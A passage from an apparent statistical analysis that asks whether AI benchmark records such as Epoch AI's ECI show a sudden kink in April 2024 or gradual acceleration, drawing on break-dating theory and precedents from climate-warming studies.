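A sparse record typically provides almost no evidence for one shape over the other. The kink and its best-fitting parabola differ by 1.3 points at the break, by 0.9 points at the two ends and by less everywhere else, while a single score typically misses the trend by more than twice as much. Even if the kink were real, the parabola would fit better in more than a third of such records.

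The same formula gives about 80 to 1 against a straight line. The actual fits give about 100 to 1 before any penalty for parameters, so the simplified record approximates the real one fairly well. Using the actual release dates raises the ratio against the quadratic only from 1.3 to 1.4.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Likelihood ratio, kink to quadratic, with 17 results | Results needed for 20 to 1 |
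|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.3 | 185 |
| Scatter of 1.6 points, as in the records since April 2024 | 2.5 | 56 |
| Slope change half as large | 1.07 | 740 |
| Kink a quarter of the way through the record | 1.7 | 92 |

The last row reflects the fact that a parabola fits a central kink best. Moving the kink to the one-quarter or three-quarter mark makes it harder to tell from a line because the total signal shrinks, but the part of the signal that a parabola can't fit grows. The 20 to 1 figure is only the typical outcome. With 185 results, the quadratic would still fit better about one time in nine.

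Waiting helps much more than adding more results within the same four years. The gap between the shapes grows as the lines extend, so doubling the length of a record with a central kink, with releases at the same rate, gives eight times the evidence. If the ECI stays on the two fitted lines and new records keep arriving at the same rate, the typical ratio should reach 20 around the start of 2029, with only about 31 records. Progress towards that ratio was slow until recently. In August 2026 the April 2024 break was halfway through the record, where a parabola matches it most closely, and the typical ratio was only about 1.6. This is consistent with the forecasting test, in which the kink and the quadratic predicted the 2026 records equally well.

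Before penalties, the real ECI fits favour the kink by a likelihood ratio of nearly 10, instead of the 1.3 that the calculation suggests. Some of the excess comes from choosing the best break date, which the calculation took as known. The rest is chance or some feature of the record that neither shape describes. The kink gains its whole advantage on five consecutive records, from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4o in May 2024. The record rose quickly and then stalled, so both curves are too low for the first two and too high for the next three, but the kink misses by less. Epoch AI's intervals for these five scores are 13 to 18 points wide.

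### Why 17 records count as fewer

The calculation treats each result as independent, but record scores depend on earlier ones. The record after one model is that model's score, and the record after two is the higher of their scores. If the two models have equal ability and independent, normally distributed errors in their scores, these records have a correlation of 0.61, because a lucky first score often remains the record after the second model. Keeping only the models that set a new record doesn't remove the dependence, since each new score has to beat an earlier record that was partly due to luck.

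Seidel and Lanzante (2004), in *An assessment of three alternatives to linear trends*, a study of atmospheric temperature, correct for dependence of this kind with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-r_1}{1+r_1}$$

Here $r_1$ is the correlation between each residual and the next. For the kink fitted to the ECI, $r_1$ is 0.23, so the 17 records carry about as much information as 11 independent ones, although the estimate of $r_1$ is very rough with so few residuals. The formula matters even more for a daily series that repeats the best score so far until a new record replaces it. Four years of daily values make more than 1,400 entries, and nearly all of them are copies of the entry before.

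Running maxima also depend on the number of models entered. The best of five equally able models is expected to score 1.16 standard deviations above their average, and the best of ten 1.54. If developers double their releases from five to ten, the record rises once by about 0.4 standard deviations, which an analyst may mistake for a small jump even though no model has become better.

Releases also come in clusters. The first four ECI records arrived within 97 days, and only one more, GPT-4, followed before the end of February 2024. Results that close together help fix the curve's level at that time but give almost no information about its bend. The kink and the parabola differ most at the break, but the important two years before it have almost no records.

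Finally, people usually test for a break because they have already noticed one. The corrected penalties of Nakajima and Ninomiya account for the search for a date within a record, but not for the choice of that record over others. Among 20 steadily improving benchmarks with independent noise, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a break significant at the 5 percent level.

### How precisely a break can be dated

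How well an analyst can date a break also depends on its type. *Jump or kink* (Chen, 2020) compares three cases and explains the difference by how much worse a curve fits when the break is placed too late by a small amount $\Delta$.

If the fitted curve misplaces a jump by $\Delta$, it misses by the full height of the jump, but only over a stretch of length $\Delta$, so the total squared miss is proportional to $\Delta$. With a kink whose two lines have to meet, moving the break by $\Delta$ shifts part of the curve by an amount proportional to $\Delta$ over a long stretch, so the total is proportional to $\Delta^2$. If the analyst fitting a kink also allows a jump, the two lines can stay where they are, with the first running on past the true break. The curve then misses only over the short stretch, by a distance proportional to $\Delta$, so the total is proportional to $\Delta^3$.

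If the whole record has length 1, noise can hide a total squared miss of about $1/n$. Setting each total equal to $1/n$ shows how precisely the date can be estimated.

| True break and fitted model | Date error shrinks in proportion to | Results needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | $1/n$ | 2 times as many |
| Kink, lines forced to meet | $1/\sqrt n$ | 4 times as many |
| Kink, jump also allowed | $1/\sqrt[3]{n}$ | 8 times as many |

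An analyst who doesn't know which shape is right therefore also dates the break less accurately. Chen proposes fitting separate lines first, then forcing them to meet if the gap at the break is small. In simulations with 100 to 2,000 results, this two-step rule dated a kink better than separate lines did, especially with many results, and dated a jump about equally well. The rule does worse when there is a real jump too small to notice. Chen argues that an analyst may reasonably ignore that case if any jump worth modelling would be large.

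When two lines meet at a kink in the middle of the record, the standard error of the kink's date is roughly $4\sigma/(d\sqrt n)$, where $d$ is the change of slope. With the ECI values, the standard error is 4.7 months, which gives a 90 percent interval about 15 months wide. Epoch AI's bootstrap gave a width of 17 months. Reducing the standard error to one month would take more than 20 times as many results.

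Even these figures assume that the break is large enough to find. When the break is small, a least squares search often gets its date badly wrong. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (2018) simulates records of 100 results with a change of level about a third as large as the noise, placed 30 percent of the way through. Over 2,000 runs, the estimated dates cluster at the true break and at both ends of the record. This is another reason to distrust a best-fitting break near either end.

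Dating a break as results come in is, in principle, not much harder than dating it in hindsight. Hüselitz, Li and Munk (2025), in *Optimal and fast online change point estimation in linear regression*, find that live monitoring shows the same gap in accuracy between jumps and kinks and loses only a logarithmic factor overall. But the guarantee concerns large samples, and a benchmark that produces four records a year has far too few.

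### Detecting a break without naming it

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a simulation that seems to contradict this. When the simulated pace of AI progress suddenly doubles, the method detects the change within two to three months.

The simulation has around 600 models spread over ten years and 30 benchmarks that become harder at a steady rate. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the method uses only the scores between 5 and 95 percent to estimate every model's capability. It then fits two lines that meet at the best-fitting date and reports an acceleration if the ratio of their slopes passes a threshold. Noise delays detection the most. Raising it from half its normal level to four times that level makes detection take about four times as long. If all models speed up instead of a quarter of them, detection comes 27 percent sooner.

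These conditions are favorable for separating the shapes. About 15 new models arrive in three months. The example noise setting equals a little under two months of progress, while the scatter in the real ECI record equals about four months of progress at the old pace.

The detector also raises many false alarms. On average, it reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none, and the rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If one monitored period in ten contained a real doubling and the method always caught it, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. The paper recommends the method only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look. On real data, the detector found a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2, so it would not have flagged the one acceleration that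 most analysts now accept.

The larger difference is that the detector tests whether two lines with different slopes fit better than one, which is the easy comparison, with a gap of 1/12. It never fits a smooth curve, and none of the simulated worlds contains one, so the results can't show whether it would distinguish a kink from gradual acceleration. It would probably flag both. If a pace rises steadily to five times its starting value, two lines fitted to the record will show the pace exactly doubling at the midpoint.

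The ECI fits are a milder case. In the kink model, the pace nearly doubles in April 2024, while in the quadratic model it rises steadily from 6 to 16 points a year over the four years. Either would justify an alarm, and a monitor who only wants to know whether progress has sped up doesn't need to choose between them.

### Two precedents from climate science

Climate scientists have argued about the same shapes for decades, with far longer records. Seidel and Lanzante used a version of BIC to compare four models of monthly temperatures: a straight line, flat steps, connected lines with kinks, and sloping lines with jumps between them. The two best models usually had very similar scores.

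The choice between jumps and connected lines hardly affected the estimate of warming at the Earth's surface between 1900 and 2002. The two best models were sloping lines with jumps and connected lines, both with breaks in 1946 and 1977. The jumps were under 0.1 degrees, so the curves nearly coincided and both gave a total warming of 0.87 degrees. A single straight line gave 0.66 degrees.

Higher in the atmosphere, the choice of shape changed the conclusions. In the lower atmosphere between 1958 and 2001, the best model had a jump of 0.35 degrees in 1977 and a total warming of 0.32, so the jump accounted for all of the net warming. The stratosphere cooled over the same period, and Seidel and Lanzante found that gradual cooling and a step down about two years after each of three volcanic eruptions were equally valid descriptions. More than 500 monthly values were not enough to choose between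 them. In a shorter satellite record of the lower atmosphere, from 1979 to 2001, the two best models were a steady trend and a flat step model, which had no break in that record and so showed no warming.

The second precedent concerns whether warming has recently sped up. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, fitted lines with unknown break dates to four global temperature records that end in 2023. All four showed faster warming from the 1960s or early 1970s, but none showed a later change.

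The temperature data since 1970 appeared to show a surge in warming. In one of the records, the strongest candidate for its start was 2012, with warming of 0.019 degrees a year before it and 0.029 after it, a rise of 53 percent. But temperatures vary from year to year, and the date was found by searching the record, so the rate would have had to more than double to be statistically significant. A surge that began in 2015 would have needed an increase of 133 percent to be detectable by 2024, because so little of the record came after it. The smallest detectable increase shrinks as more years of data accumulate. For a surge starting in 2010, it falls from 84 percent in 2024 to 58 percent in 2030 and 39 percent in 2040.

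Beaulieu and colleagues also show how easily an analyst could have found a surge in warming. Warm years tend to follow warm years, and an analyst whose model ignores this pattern will find several changes after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012. The team chose not to test only for an increase, which would have made a surge easier to detect, because testing for an increase that the same data suggested overstates its significance. Analysts of benchmark records can also go wrong by ignoring dependence between successive results or by testing for a rise they have already seen in the data.

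In 2026, Foster and Rahmstorf reported that warming had accelerated significantly, which the 2024 study by Beaulieu and colleagues could not yet detect. According to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015*, they used the same statistical method as the 2024 study but first removed natural influences on temperature. Beaulieu and colleagues had suggested that accounting for the El Niño cycle would allow earlier detection. The extra certainty came largely from reducing the noise, as there was only a little more data.

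The dispute is not quite settled. A March 2026 discussion on the climate science blog RealClimate (2026) includes the phrase "some evidence for acceleration". The statistician Robert Lund, who co-wrote the 2024 study, was still less sure that the pace had changed, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*. This exchange was only about whether the pace had changed at all, which is an easier question than whether it changed suddenly or gradually.

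### What would help

The climate case suggests reducing the noise first. Halving the scatter helps as much as collecting four times as many results. Most of the scatter in the ECI comes from the old models. The six records before April 2024 typically lie 4.3 points from the fitted kink, compared with 1.6 for the eleven since. Running the old models on more of the current benchmarks, while developers still make them available, would help identify the shape more than testing another dozen new models. It would help most for the five records between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which now give the kink its advantage. Retesting can't remove the scatter caused by the irregular arrival of good models.

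Testing old and new methods side by side also measures a jump directly. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, SuperVision beat the best conventional entry by 9.8 points on the same photographs, so measuring the gap doesn't require extrapolating from the two earlier contests. To learn whether the pace of improvement also changed, someone would have had to keep improving the conventional methods and entering them in later years, but most teams had switched to neural networks by 2013.

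Pooling benchmarks is a cheaper way to get more points. Kaddoura's method for panel data looks for kinks that many series share and, with enough data, recovers both their number and their dates. In the ideal case, eleven benchmarks with 17 results each would supply the 185 points that the ECI lacks. But the same AI models appear on all of them, so an unusually good model raises every series at once. If the errors of any two benchmarks have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ benchmarks are worth only

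$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and never more than $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred benchmarks are worth less than two. To be worth eleven, the errors would need a correlation below about 0.09, which is hard to imagine for tests of the same models. The benchmarks would also have to bend at the same date, and an index such as the ECI already uses up much of the gain by combining many benchmarks into one score.

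A longer history would also help. ImageNet has only two results from before 2012, but the Swedish Chess Computer Association has published ratings of chess programs since 1984, which gives 28 year-end leaders up to 2011. With that many evenly spaced results, a kink in the middle would typically beat a quadratic by 20 to 1 if the slope changed by about one standard deviation of the scatter per year. Reaching that margin with 17 results over the ECI's four years would require a change of about eight standard deviations per year, but the actual change is about 2.5.

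The chess list mixes better programs with faster computers, and it doesn't show how fast image recognition was improving before 2012. But it could show how far a record departs from its own trend over decades of fairly steady work, and so how often a year like 2012 occurs without a lasting change behind it.
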